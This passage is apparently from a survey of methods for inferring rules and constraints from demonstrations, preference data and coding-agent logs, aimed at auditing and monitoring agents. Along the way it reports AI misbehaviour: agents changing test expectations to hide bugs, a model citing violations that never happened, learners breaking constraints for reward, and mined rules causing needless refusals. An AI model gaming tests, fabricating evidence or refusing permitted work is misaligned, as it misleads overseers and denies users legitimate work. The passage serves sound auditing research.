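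The method works well when the list is well chosen. In one simulation, an agent had to visit five places, three of them in a fixed order, while avoiding threats. With ten or more demonstrations, the correct formula was among the five most probable. Shah and colleagues report over 90% similarity to the correct formula both in simulation and for setting a real dinner table. They measure similarity as the number of conditions the two formulas share divided by the number that appear in either. The method sometimes added unnecessary orderings, which they say over-constrain the task but don't cause incorrect behavior. That's fair for a robot following the rule, but a monitor using it would raise false alarms when the task was done correctly in a different order.

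Another approach is to ask how often an agent acting at random would satisfy the rule. If nearly any behavior would, the expert's success is weak evidence that the expert was following it. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, turn this into a score. If N is the number of demonstrations, p the share of them that satisfy the rule and q the probability that random actions satisfy it, the score is

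N × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

They only consider rules for which p is at least q. When every demonstration satisfies the rule, the score is N ln(1/q). The rule "true" scores zero because its q is 1.

We can try this on the deploy rules by drawing five events at random, with each of the five kinds equally likely. Rule A holds with probability 54%, C with 74% and B with 78%. All three fit the recorded sessions, so A scores highest because it is the least likely to hold by chance, and the spurious C scores above the useful B. Random behavior rarely breaks B because breaking it requires an edit followed by a deploy with no pass in between. The score measures how surprising it is that the expert satisfied a rule, not how useful the rule is.

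In the main experiment, a simulated robot already had instructions to recharge and avoid lava, and five demonstrations were meant to teach it not to recharge while wet. The method found exactly this rule among 930 candidates in about 95 seconds, after calculating q for only 172 of them. The result also depends on the list of candidates, because a stricter version of a rule never scores lower if the same demonstrations satisfy both. A rule that listed the five demonstrations would have scored higher than the right one if it had been a candidate.

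*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) later reduced the search's running time from exponential to polynomial in the length of an episode. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) extended the search to very large classes of rules, such as all finite automata. But choosing what to compare a coding agent against still seems difficult. Nearly everything a competent agent does would look deliberate compared with an agent that typed at random, which would almost never pass a test.

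In *Explaining Multi-Stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) use a third kind of evidence. They assume that the expert was trying to keep some quantity low, such as path length, while obeying an unknown formula. If the expert took a detour, the formula probably ruled out the direct route. They applied the method to a robot arm with seven joints and to a quadrotor drone.

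This seems the most promising of the three ideas for rules like C. Suppose running the tests takes time and the agent wants to finish quickly. It could have released the code straight after the edit, so testing first is evidence of a rule about testing. A second release would also have taken time, and nothing in the recorded sessions called for one, so its absence is no evidence for C. The method still can't separate A from B, because no recorded agent edited its code after a passing test. It also depends on judging the drawbacks of each action correctly. An agent might run tests because the results help it fix bugs, and a miner that counted only the time testing takes would infer a rule where there was only a habit. Inverse logic-constraint learning starts from similar reasoning about what an expert avoids.

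### Rules about measurements

LTLf works with events that either happen or don't. Signal temporal logic (STL) can express rules with numerical thresholds and time limits, such as requiring a car to stay at least 10 meters behind the car in front for the next three seconds.

STL also has a measure of how comfortably a signal satisfies a formula, called robustness. For "the gap is at least 10", the robustness at one moment is the gap minus 10. "Always" takes the smallest value over the time window and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. For the rule that the gap is always at least 10 meters, two short recordings give:

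- Gaps of 14, 12 and 11 meters: min(4, 2, 1) = 1, so the car satisfies the rule with 1 meter to spare.
- Gaps of 14, 9 and 11 meters: min(4, −1, 1) = −1, so it breaks the rule by 1 meter.

Robustness can be used to mine the threshold itself. For the template "the gap is always at least c", the largest value of c that fits the first recording alone is 11. But this is the same kind of rule as Daikon's finding that an array always had between 7 and 13 elements, and the next recording may well refute it.

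*Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) deals with this by using a simulator. One program finds the tightest parameters that fit the traces it has, and a second searches the simulator for a run that breaks the resulting rule. Because robustness is a number, the search can move towards inputs that make it smaller, even before it finds a violation. If it finds a run in which the gap falls to 8 meters, the first program adds that run to the data and lowers c to 8. The programs repeat these steps until the search finds no more violations. The researchers used this method on models of a car's transmission and an engine's air supply.

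This is much better than waiting for the right trace to turn up, although failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove a rule. But the loop shares Houdini's problem of treating whatever the system does as acceptable. If a faulty controller sometimes lets the gap shrink to 2 meters, the loop will report that the gap is always at least 2 meters. Similarly, with a simulated coding agent, sessions with two releases would refute C, as we want, but an agent that released untested code would also refute B. Someone has to decide for each violation whether the rule or the system is wrong.

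### Noisy labels, chance and richer data

The discussion so far has assumed that every label is correct, but real labels are often wrong. The overview *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022) lists measurement noise and uncertainty about the right category as causes. A miner that has to fit every trace will distort its formula to fit the mistakes. Raha and colleagues therefore also define a version of the problem in which the formula may misclassify a fixed share of the traces.

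Allowing some errors is sensible when the data is noisy but risky when failures are rare. With 97 good sessions, 3 bad ones and a tolerance of 5%, the formula "true", which accepts every session, qualifies because it gets only the 3 bad sessions wrong. An auditor looking for rare violations would need to count errors on bad sessions separately.

Some systems behave differently from run to run, so no single trace can show whether they are acceptable. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) replace labeled traces with labeled Markov chains, which give the probability of each next step. The rules they learn can limit how likely an event is. For example, a rule could limit an agent to releasing untested code in fewer than 1% of sessions.

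Kouteili and colleagues address a different limitation. Most miners need someone to turn the data into events first, but these logs contain numbers, such as the coordinates of the player and the holes. When the numbers were encoded directly as bits, the miner returned rules such as "eventually, bit 1 of x is true", which separated the traces but had no useful meaning. Their tool therefore works out how each value changes, for example that a move adds 1 to x, then compares the variables with each other and passes the results to Bolt as events. Their logic, a finite-trace version of Temporal Stream Logic, can express both the changes and their order.

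The researchers then tested each mined rule by building a player that followed it. In FrozenLake, a player built from 12 good and 12 bad traces won on all 50 unseen boards. The best method that copied the demonstrated moves won on 42 after 1,000 demonstrations. However, the tool can't find every number that matters. In blackjack, the researchers had to supply the threshold of 17 at which a player stops taking cards.

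Varied data mattered more than the number of traces in CliffWalking, a game in which the player must walk around a cliff. When every training board had a cliff one cell high, the miner learned that the player may be in the bottom row only in the first column or the goal's column. This rule is correct for those boards, but on test boards with cliffs up to three cells high, the resulting player won only 17 of 50 games, whether the miner had 4 traces of each label or 20. With 4 traces of each label from boards of different sizes, the player won all 50.

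## How are constraints inferred from what experts avoid?

Chou, Ozay and Berenson treated an expert's detour as evidence of a rule. A larger field, called constraint inference or inverse constrained reinforcement learning, uses the same idea to infer which states and actions are forbidden. Much of this work comes from robotics, where it's often easy to write down the goal but hard to list everything the robot should avoid on the way.

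### The constrained decision problem

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A constrained problem adds a cost for undesirable states and actions, and a limit on that cost. The task, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) define it in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, is essentially to find the policy that maximizes

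E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

Here r and c are the reward and cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ at step t, E is the average over runs, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The constraint is hard if the limit ε is zero, which means the system may never incur a cost, and soft if ε is above zero. For example, if entering a room has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05, a robot may enter it in about one run in twenty (ignoring γ). An auditor can find a breach of a hard constraint in a single trace, but checking a soft constraint takes many runs because it limits an average.

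Constraint inference works backwards. It starts with the reward and the expert's demonstrations, and looks for the cost.

### A detour in a small grid

Suppose a robot has to get from S to G. It moves one cell up, down, left or right at a time and loses one point per step. The stars mark the expert's route.

```
.  .  .  .  .
.  *  *  *  .
S  *  X  *  G
```

The direct route along the bottom row takes four steps, but the expert took six to go around X. The expert visited all the other cells on the direct route, so only X can explain the detour. If the expert had moved up immediately and come down only at the end, any of the three cells between S and G could have been the reason.

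The top row is different because the shortest route through it takes eight steps, so a sensible expert would avoid it whether or not it was allowed. Its cells are therefore undetermined, for the same reason that logs without a second release provide little evidence about rule C.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) turns this reasoning into a method. It marks every cell on a demonstrated path as safe, generates paths that would have earned more reward, and looks for a set of unsafe cells that would rule out all of those paths. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a later method that chooses new start and goal points so that the next demonstration reduces uncertainty about the constraints. In this example, it would help to ask the expert to cross from the top left corner to the top right. If the expert went straight across, that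 would show that the whole top row is safe.

### Finding the most likely constraints

Experts aren't perfectly efficient, so *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that the probability of a path is proportional to e raised to its reward. If each step has a reward of −1, a six-step path is e⁻² ≈ 0.135 times as likely as a four-step one.

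If we only consider paths of up to six steps, the grid has one four-step path and 17 six-step paths, including some that double back. With no constraint, the probability of the expert's path is

0.135 / (1 + 17 × 0.135) ≈ 4.1%

If X is off limits, only four equally likely paths remain, so the probability of the demonstrated path rises from 4.1% to 25%. One demonstration therefore multiplies the odds that X is off limits by about six, and ten similar ones would multiply them by about 70 million. Forbidding a cell in the top row would not change the path's probability, because no six-step path goes there.

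However, forbidding every cell the expert didn't visit raises the probability to 100%. Scobee and Sastry point out that this will always be the best answer if the method can choose any set of constraints. Formulas mined from good traces alone also tend to be too tight. Their method therefore adds one constraint at a time, choosing the one that rules out the behavior with the highest total probability without ruling out any demonstration. It stops when the improvement in fit falls below a threshold. They prove that the constraints chosen this way rule out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

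The threshold doesn't fully solve the problem. With our single demonstration, the method would first forbid X and then the cells above S and G, because forbidding each one doubles the probability of the expert's path. That improvement is about seven times Scobee and Sastry's threshold. More demonstrations would help, since other experts would probably walk through those cells.

The experiments show both kinds of error. In a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the constraints the method found were correct, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left. The goal was to the right, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed. In a second experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected the obstacle but missed some of the cells it covered and wrongly marked three free cells as forbidden. A lower threshold might have filled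 in the missing cells, but with more spurious ones. The method also requires perfect demonstrations, because one violation of a constraint is enough to prevent the method from learning it.

### Neural cost functions

Listing cells is only practical in small worlds. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network that gives each state and action a score between 0 and 1, with scores near 1 meaning "allowed". Training alternates between two steps:

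- Train a policy to collect as much reward as possible under the current scores.
- Compare its runs with the expert's, then raise the scores of what the expert did and lower the scores of what the policy did.

In the grid, the first policy would go through X, X's score would fall, and the next policy would go around it. Once the policy behaves like the expert, the two adjustments cancel out. A penalty on low scores makes the network less likely to forbid more than necessary.

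The researchers tested this on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose state consists of 113 numbers. They put part of the area behind the robot off limits, because walking backwards was the easier way to earn reward. Both their method and a rival based on imitation learning matched the expert. But when the researchers transferred the learned constraints to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a simpler robot with a different goal, only their method worked. With the rival's constraints, the new robots never entered the forbidden area, but they collected less reward than robots trained without constraints. Apparently those constraints ruled out far too much, which could not be seen from the original robot's performance.

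Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a common benchmark from simulated robots and recorded highway traffic. They chose the constraints themselves, since nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers follow. To score a learned constraint, they train a policy under it and measure how often the policy breaks the true constraint and how much reward it collects before that. This works for training a good robot, but it can't detect a constraint that forbids harmless states the policy has no reason to visit.

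Liu, Luo and colleagues also say it's reasonable to infer that places no expert visits must be unsafe. This inference works in their robot tasks, since they deliberately put the forbidden area where the reward would lead the robot. In the small grid, it would wrongly mark the top row as unsafe.

The paper's own method can at least represent doubt. For each state and action, the network returns a Beta distribution over how allowed the action is. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, while Beta(50, 50) is concentrated around 0.5. Both average 0.5, so a single score can't distinguish no evidence from plenty of mixed evidence. An auditor would want a flat distribution for the top row, but the network still has to extrapolate these distributions to states that nobody visited.

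Most of these methods also let the policy explore during training, which can mean breaking the constraint to learn it. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a method that needs only safe demonstrations. It first trains a model of how the system moves. If the model predicts that a small change to the expert's path would have earned more reward, the expert was probably at the limit of what the constraint allowed. The method also generates nearby runs that would earn more and treats them as examples of forbidden behavior. In simulations published in October 2026, it recovered constraints better and produced safer policies than earlier methods that learn from fixed data. However, it only generates runs near the demonstrations, so it would presumably leave the top row undetermined too.

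### Is it a constraint or a preference?

The methods above mostly assume that the reward is known. Without this assumption, different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behavior.

Suppose the expert in the grid always takes the best route. The expert will avoid X if it is off limits, like a cliff. The expert will also avoid X if it is more like a puddle, where crossing only adds a three-point penalty, because the direct route would then total seven points and the detour six. Now suppose someone blocks the cell directly above X, so that the shortest detour takes eight steps. The expert would take the eight steps to avoid a cliff but would walk through a puddle. An auditor can't determine from the original demonstrations whether the rule is "never cross X" or "don't cross X unless it's worth it".

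Liu, Xu and colleagues explain that researchers assume a known reward to make the constraint identifiable. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward instead, has a similar problem. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that if the reward can be any function, the inferred reward may fail under slightly different dynamics and new constraints. Restricting the kinds of reward considered can fix this.

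If penalties and prohibitions are so similar, constraints may not need their own learning method, as Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth argued in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The usual method trains a policy on the reward minus λ times the cost, and adjusts λ until the policy keeps the cost within the limit. But the method also learns the cost, so instead of setting λ to 10, it could learn a cost ten times as large. λ is therefore redundant as long as the network can produce costs of any size, and removing it leaves ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with the known reward added in.

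Hugessen and colleagues tested the simple version on the benchmark's five robot tasks. On average, it broke the true constraint less often than the benchmark's version of Anwar and colleagues' method. With three adjustments to make training more stable, it also collected more reward. The experiments are weaker evidence than the mathematics, because results varied a lot between repeated runs and the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms. Hugessen and colleagues don't conclude that the simple version is always better.

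If the scale of a learned cost is arbitrary, an auditor can learn little from a cost of 5 without the reward it was learned alongside, and anyone who transfers the cost to a new task has to rescale it.

### When failure is unavoidable

Even with the right reward, a learned constraint may describe something other than the failures people care about. Suppose the failure is a car hitting a tree. A car heading for the tree at high speed from one meter away hasn't failed yet, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash. In control theory, the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, including the failures themselves, is called a backward reachable tube.

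A safe expert never enters any part of the tube, so safe demonstrations can't show which part of it is the tree. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that an ideal learner recovers the whole tube. Their learner compares how often an unconstrained policy and the expert visit each state, and gives the state a cost of

log(policy's visits / expert's visits)

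This is infinite for exactly those states the expert never visits. The proof assumes that the expert sometimes visits each state from which it can still avoid failure. Without that assumption, safe states the expert never visits, like the grid's top row, would also look forbidden.

The researchers checked the result with a simulated car driving around a circular obstacle. They used about 200 demonstrations for each of two versions, one agile and one with less than half the range of control. The learned constraints roughly matched the tubes they had calculated separately. The less agile car's tube was larger, while the agile car's nearly matched the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues note that earlier studies commonly used agile systems, which gave the impression that these methods learn the failures themselves.

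The constraint doesn't transfer well between vehicles because the tube depends on what a vehicle can do. At 20 meters per second, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 meters to stop, while a truck that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50. A constraint learned from truck drivers would forbid being 40 meters from an obstacle at that speed, even though the car can stop in time. A constraint learned from an extremely agile vehicle does transfer, because it is just the obstacle, and the new vehicle can plan around it using its own brakes.

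Using the car's constraint to monitor the truck would be dangerous, because at 30 meters the truck satisfies the constraint but can no longer stop. A planner that looked ahead could detect this, but a monitor that checked only the current state would not. For a shield on the car, though, the tube is more useful than a list of failures, because the shield has to act while failure is still avoidable.

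### A game between formulas and a learner

Most of the constraints so far depend only on the current state and action. Under Rule B, however, whether the agent may deploy depends on whether it has edited the code since the last passing test. Someone could add that fact to the state, but only if they already suspected the rule. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) instead searches for temporal formulas. Its method, inverse logic-constraint learning, is a game between a formula search and a learner.

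The search keeps a population of formulas, swaps parts between them, makes random changes and tunes their numerical thresholds. A formula scores higher when it rejects more of the learner's past runs, but it scores zero if it rejects any demonstration. A penalty on size favors short formulas. The learner then tries to collect as much reward as possible while obeying the best formula, and the method adds its new runs to the ones the search tries to reject. The method also converts the formula into an automaton and adds the automaton's current state to the learner's observations, which gives the learner the memory it needs.

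The learner thus supplies the bad traces that demonstrations lack. Suppose a coding agent earned reward for releasing quickly. An unconstrained learner would produce (edit, deploy). The search might then infer the constraint "a test eventually passes", which the learner could satisfy by testing after the release. Each new shortcut would push the search closer to rule A. The search would reach rule B only if the learner found a benefit in editing again after a passing test and then skipping the next test.

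But the search treats all of the learner's runs as bad. If every release earned a reward, the learner would make several tested releases per session, and the search would favor the spurious rule C. Favoring C would be correct if the experts could have released again and chose not to, but wrong if each of them had only one task to do.

Cho, Jang and Park tested the method on two navigation tasks, a wiping task and a task where a robot inserts a peg into a shallow hole. Each navigation task had 20 demonstrations and the others had 100. In one navigation task, the true rule was that the robot must stay more than 0.2 units from red regions at all times, and more than 0.25 from blue regions until it came within 0.08 of a green one. The learned formula had thresholds of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081.

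In new environments, the method violated the true rules less often than five other methods on every task. The other methods' violation rates were above 85.9%, with one exception. Three of the five learn constraints on single states and actions, so they were unlikely to learn rules about order.

A system can break the true rule because the learned formula is wrong or because the system doesn't obey the formula. In the peg task, with holes tilted much further than in training, 63.3% of runs broke the true rule. Among runs that obeyed an example formula, 11.2% did. Many of the violations therefore seem to come from the learner, which sometimes broke the formula to get more reward. Across the four tasks, an average of 7.8% of the runs that obeyed the example formulas broke the true rules. The researchers also used a learned formula to train a real robot arm, which inserted pegs into holes tilted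 at −25°, 60° and 90° after up to four hours of practice on each.

### Reading a formula and reading a network

An auditor can find mistakes in these formulas without running anything. The learned navigation formula has the form "(always far from red, and far from blue) until near green". Under the usual definition of *until*, a robot that starts next to a green region satisfies this immediately, so it may then drive into red, which the true rule never allows. The learned peg formula requires the peg's tilt to be between 34.68° and 39.44° at some point, whereas the true rule has only a lower limit, of 34.88°. The upper limit may just reflect how the demonstrators happened to move, like Daikon's finding that arrays had between 7 and 13 elements.

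A person can prevent such additions by writing the formula's structure and leaving only the thresholds to the algorithm. Yifru and Baheri (2024) do this with signal temporal logic in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a few runs labeled safe or unsafe, and a person labels new runs as the policy improves. This takes human time, but the policy's behavior doesn't automatically count as good or bad.

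A neural cost function is much harder to inspect. Qadri and colleagues could plot theirs because the car's state had only three numbers, but they still had to choose a cutoff (0.6) for what counted as unsafe. Nobody can plot a function of Ant's 113 numbers. A low "allowed" score may also mean only that a state is unfamiliar. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, point out that the network normally used estimates whether an action resembles the demonstrations but doesn't identify the constraints behind them. They also criticize the common practice of multiplying the scores of all the steps in a run. If each of 100 steps scores 0.99, the whole run scores 0.37, although no single step looks suspicious.

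A monitor can evaluate a constraint at every step, whether the constraint is a formula or a network. When a formula fails, the monitor can report which condition failed, for example that the agent came too close to blue before reaching green. A network outputs only a number, so someone has to work out what caused it.

However, the formula's advantage depends on having meaningful measurements. Cho, Jang and Park gave their method the robot's distance to each colored region. If the robot had only camera images, someone would have to build a program to measure the distances, and the auditor would have to check that program too.

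## Are rules mined from language-model data precise enough to check?

Researchers who mine rules from language-model data usually write them in plain English and let another language model decide when they apply. They do this because nobody can measure whether an answer is polite, or whether an agent changed a test to hide a bug, the way a program can measure a robot's distance from a red region.

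Much of this data consists of preference judgments. Someone reads a question and two answers and picks the better one, and developers train chatbots on thousands of these choices. The data doesn't include the reasons for them.

### From choices to principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to recover the reasons. In ordinary constitutional AI, people write a constitution, a list of principles such as "select the more polite output", and a model uses it to judge answers. The inverse problem is to find the constitution c that maximizes

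agreement(p_o, p_M(c)) subject to |c| ≤ n

Here p_o is the original set of choices, and p_M(c) is the set a language model M makes with c in its prompt. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets match, and n is the maximum number of principles.

The method has five steps:

1. A model reads a pair of answers and the recorded choice, and proposes principles that would explain it.
2. An algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
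3. It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. For each of these principles and each pair, a model decides whether the principle favors the first answer, favors the second or doesn't apply.
5. The method discards principles that don't help to predict the choices, or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs, and keeps the n with the most correct predictions minus incorrect ones.

Oca drops a candidate invariant the first time it fails, but a principle mined from language-model data only has to be right more often than it is wrong. For example, one principle that Findeis and colleagues tested was to choose the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to 97% of 5,115 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and matched 57% of the choices. The principle describes a tendency, so no single choice can refute it. Length may also not be why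 people chose those responses, since longer answers often contain more information. Findeis and colleagues warn that their principles correlate with the choices but may not have caused them.

High agreement can also be misleading, because language models often predict ordinary preferences well without a constitution, having been trained on similar ones. The researchers therefore reversed every choice in one dataset and mined a constitution from the result. On new pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without the constitution and 66% with it, so the principles contained useful information. But GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so the 66% depends on GPT-4o as well as on the text.

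In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) tried to mine more general principles, because the original method had produced some like "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq" (a hot sauce). When they generated the preferences from five known principles, a judge using the mined constitutions recovered 92% to 94% of the choices. On 500 real pairs about harmlessness, the judge recovered 60.65% with the original method and 60.75% with their best version. It still recovered 56.6% with a control constitution of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, so the mined principles added only about four points. These pairs are hard, though, and Henneking and Beger note that people also struggle to guess the choices.

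### Finding features without asking for principles

Another method looks for patterns in the answers before asking a model to describe them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues convert each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild this difference from 32 features, only about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers differ, for example "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how much each feature affects the choice between answers, after adjusting for length.

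The features predict choices fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.672 on average, while a reward model (a neural network trained to predict the choices) scored 0.766. Across five datasets, 43 of the top 50 features were statistically significant predictors, compared with 28 of 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI.

A feature's value appeals to auditors because it is a number that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but what they read is the feature's description. To see how well the descriptions matched the values, Movva and colleagues had a model read each description and mark which answer fitted it better. The model's marks had an average correlation of 0.33 with the features' actual values. The researchers discarded descriptions without a significant correlation, which left about 20 of the 32 features per dataset. Even the remaining descriptions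 are only a starting point, and the researchers recommend reading examples as well.

Reading examples can reveal errors in the data. In data from LMArena (the new name for Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The examples showed that people often chose unsafe answers over correct refusals of toxic requests. The researchers reversed the choice in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original data and 25% for guessing. Its other abilities did not get worse.

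In another dataset, answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The examples suggest that they lost because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since most of the annotators were politically center or left. "Avoid mentioning sustainability" would be a spurious rule because it would penalize good answers to questions about the environment.

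Some preferences can't be mined. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, the choices contain no evidence about formality, just as sessions with a single release contain no evidence for or against rule C.

### When two principles conflict

Even good principles can point in opposite directions. Findeis and colleagues mined separate constitutions from two groups of annotators, and found that one group seemed to prefer concise answers while the other often preferred more detail. Suppose a constitution contains both of these principles:

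- Select the more concise response.
- Select the more thorough response.

One user asks how many days there are in a leap year, and another asks how to move photos to a new phone. Each gets a choice between a one-line answer and a ten-line answer. Most people would presumably want the short answer to the first question and the long answer to the second. In both cases, one principle favors the short answer and the other favors the long one. Any method that looks only at which answer each principle favors will therefore treat the two cases identically and get one of them wrong.

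Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compare several ways to combine principles, which they call executors. Three of them would handle our example like this:

- A majority vote is tied at one each. The researchers break ties in favor of whichever answer comes first, so swapping the answers changes the winner.
- A priority vote follows the applicable principle that was most accurate on the training data. If that is "thorough", the long answer wins both times.
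- A model judge reads the questions and probably gets both right. But it does so by using its own idea of what people want, because nothing in the constitution distinguishes the two cases.

The researchers tested the executors with six language models on three preference datasets. They also tried a refined method for finding principles. It drops weak candidates early and rewrites mediocre ones after showing a model where they succeed and fail. The table gives average results on new pairs.

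| | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Accuracy of the priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy of a small decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Agreement between judge and majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |

With the original principles, the model judge and the majority vote disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs, although both used the same constitution. Neither is necessarily wrong, because the constitution doesn't specify how to combine its principles.

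Refinement improved the judge's accuracy by only one point, which is within the margin of error. The change in the majority vote seems more important for auditing. Many refined principles include exceptions. One favors specific details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". We need conditions like this to answer our two questions. Clifford and colleagues suggest that a judge fills the gaps in vague principles with its own preferences. If so, refinement puts some of those preferences into the text, where people can read them, even though the judge's score barely changes.

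The decision tree is the easiest executor to follow step by step, but it was the least accurate. One likely reason is that small trees can't reproduce a majority vote. The researchers prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d − 1)/2) endpoints to do so for an odd number d of principles, which means at least 16,384 endpoints for 29 principles.

Two constitutions can have similar accuracy but contain different principles. On the PRISM dataset, constitutions mined with DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini reached 65.7% and 66.0% accuracy. The first had principles about understanding the user's concern and staying in character, while the second had principles about cash-flow advice and not mentioning past recipe failures. The researchers picked these two runs because their scores were so close, so the comparison doesn't show how often this happens. It does show that an auditor can't treat a constitution's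 accuracy as proof that it contains the real reasons.

### The judge is part of the rule

Besides the executor, disagreement also comes from the step before the principles are combined, in which a model labels which answer each one favors. When two different models both labeled a principle as applicable, their labels for the favored answer matched 72.2% of the time with the original principles and 73.0% with the refined ones. When the researchers ran the same model twice, its labels matched 80.5% of the time.

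Better models might narrow the gap. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed on 79.9% of the original principles' votes, almost as often as a model agreed with itself. Pairs that included GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest model, agreed on about 66%. These figures come from small samples and have wide margins of error. Even if models agreed with each other as often as with themselves, about one vote in five would still change.

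Plain-language rules have no fixed truth conditions on their own. The definitions of LTLf determine whether rule B holds once we know the events in a session. But whether one answer is "clearer" than another depends on the judge, which the principle doesn't specify. In Findeis and colleagues' formula, the judge is the M in p_M(c). If we fix the model, its prompt and its settings, and either remove the randomness or store each verdict, every principle has a definite result for every pair, and an auditor can count how often it holds. If someone later replaces the judge with a newer model, the rule may change even though its wording stays the same.

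Rule B also depends on what counts as a "pass", but a programmer can look that up, which isn't possible for "clearer" as a language model uses the word.

### Rules mined from agents' failures

Plain language does have a big advantage, which is that it can express rules our five events can't, such as a ban on rewriting a failing test instead of fixing the bug. Dai and Wang give a simplified version of that rule to illustrate AgentGuard, their rule-mining system. It has five fields:

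- When: the task is to fix the source code, and a test reveals the bug.
- Do not: change what the test expects in order to get around the failure.
- Unless: the task explicitly includes correcting the test.
- Instead: fix the code and run the test again.
- Apply at: the stages where the agent changes the project and checks its work.

The rules came from 461 logs in which reviewers had already marked an abnormal action. Each log produced one finding, which became a candidate rule linked to its evidence. Dai and Wang then removed duplicates and merged specific rules into general ones, but only if the general rule restricted no additional legitimate work. This left 15 rules. Deciding whether one of these rules restricts more than another requires a judgment about meaning, unlike comparing two LTLf formulas. Because every log contained a failure, the data provided little evidence about which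 good sessions a rule might disrupt.

The links matter, and need to be checked, because models can invent evidence. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and Qian (2026) gave a model records that contained no violations and asked it to improve an agent's safeguards. In some conditions, it cited violations that never happened and proposed rules to prevent them. In one-shot proposals, it did this only when the records contained a pattern that looked like a rule, the set of possible rules was open-ended and the instructions assumed there had been failures. The researchers could identify the inventions because a program compared every cited violation with the records, byte by byte.

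AgentGuard's rules made abnormal runs much rarer and raised the share of fully successful runs from 21.7% to 35.0%. A run was fully successful if the agent avoided abnormal behavior, handled the planted trap correctly and finished all the legitimate work it could. The rules also caused the needless refusals mentioned earlier. The share of runs in which the agent finished the legitimate work fell from 49% to 42%, but the drop could be due to chance.

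The improvement is large, but it's unclear how far it generalizes because all 600 runs used the same snapshot of one repository, Click, a Python library for building command-line programs. The three reviewers agreed closely, but they could tell which runs had the rules because the rules appeared in the logs. That could have influenced their judgments, especially subjective ones such as whether a refusal was needless.

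The AgentGuard experiment also lacked a third group of runs with irrelevant rules, which would have shown how much the content of the rules mattered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, tested Claude Code on 58 bug-fixing tasks. Claude Code solved 50.0% without a rules file and 63.8% with either expert-curated rules or rules taken at random from other people's projects. All seven kinds of rules file they tried did better than none, although none of these differences was statistically significant on its own. Perhaps almost any list of rules makes an agent more careful. This probably doesn't explain all of AgentGuard's effect, which was much larger and concerned the kinds of failure its rules describe.

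AgentGuard's rules were also only advice in the agent's prompt, and did not change the agent's permissions or block any action. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, similarly found that a rules file worked as advice and that its effect depended on the agent. Enforcing a rule requires intercepting the agent's tool calls and deciding whether each one breaks the rule.

### How these rules do on the five audit tests

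Plain-language rules do best on readability. Three machine-learning researchers rated 47 of Movva and colleagues' features, and the majority considered every one interpretable. But the disagreements between models show that a rule can seem clear and still be ambiguous. The ratings also don't measure whether readable explanations help reviewers make better decisions.

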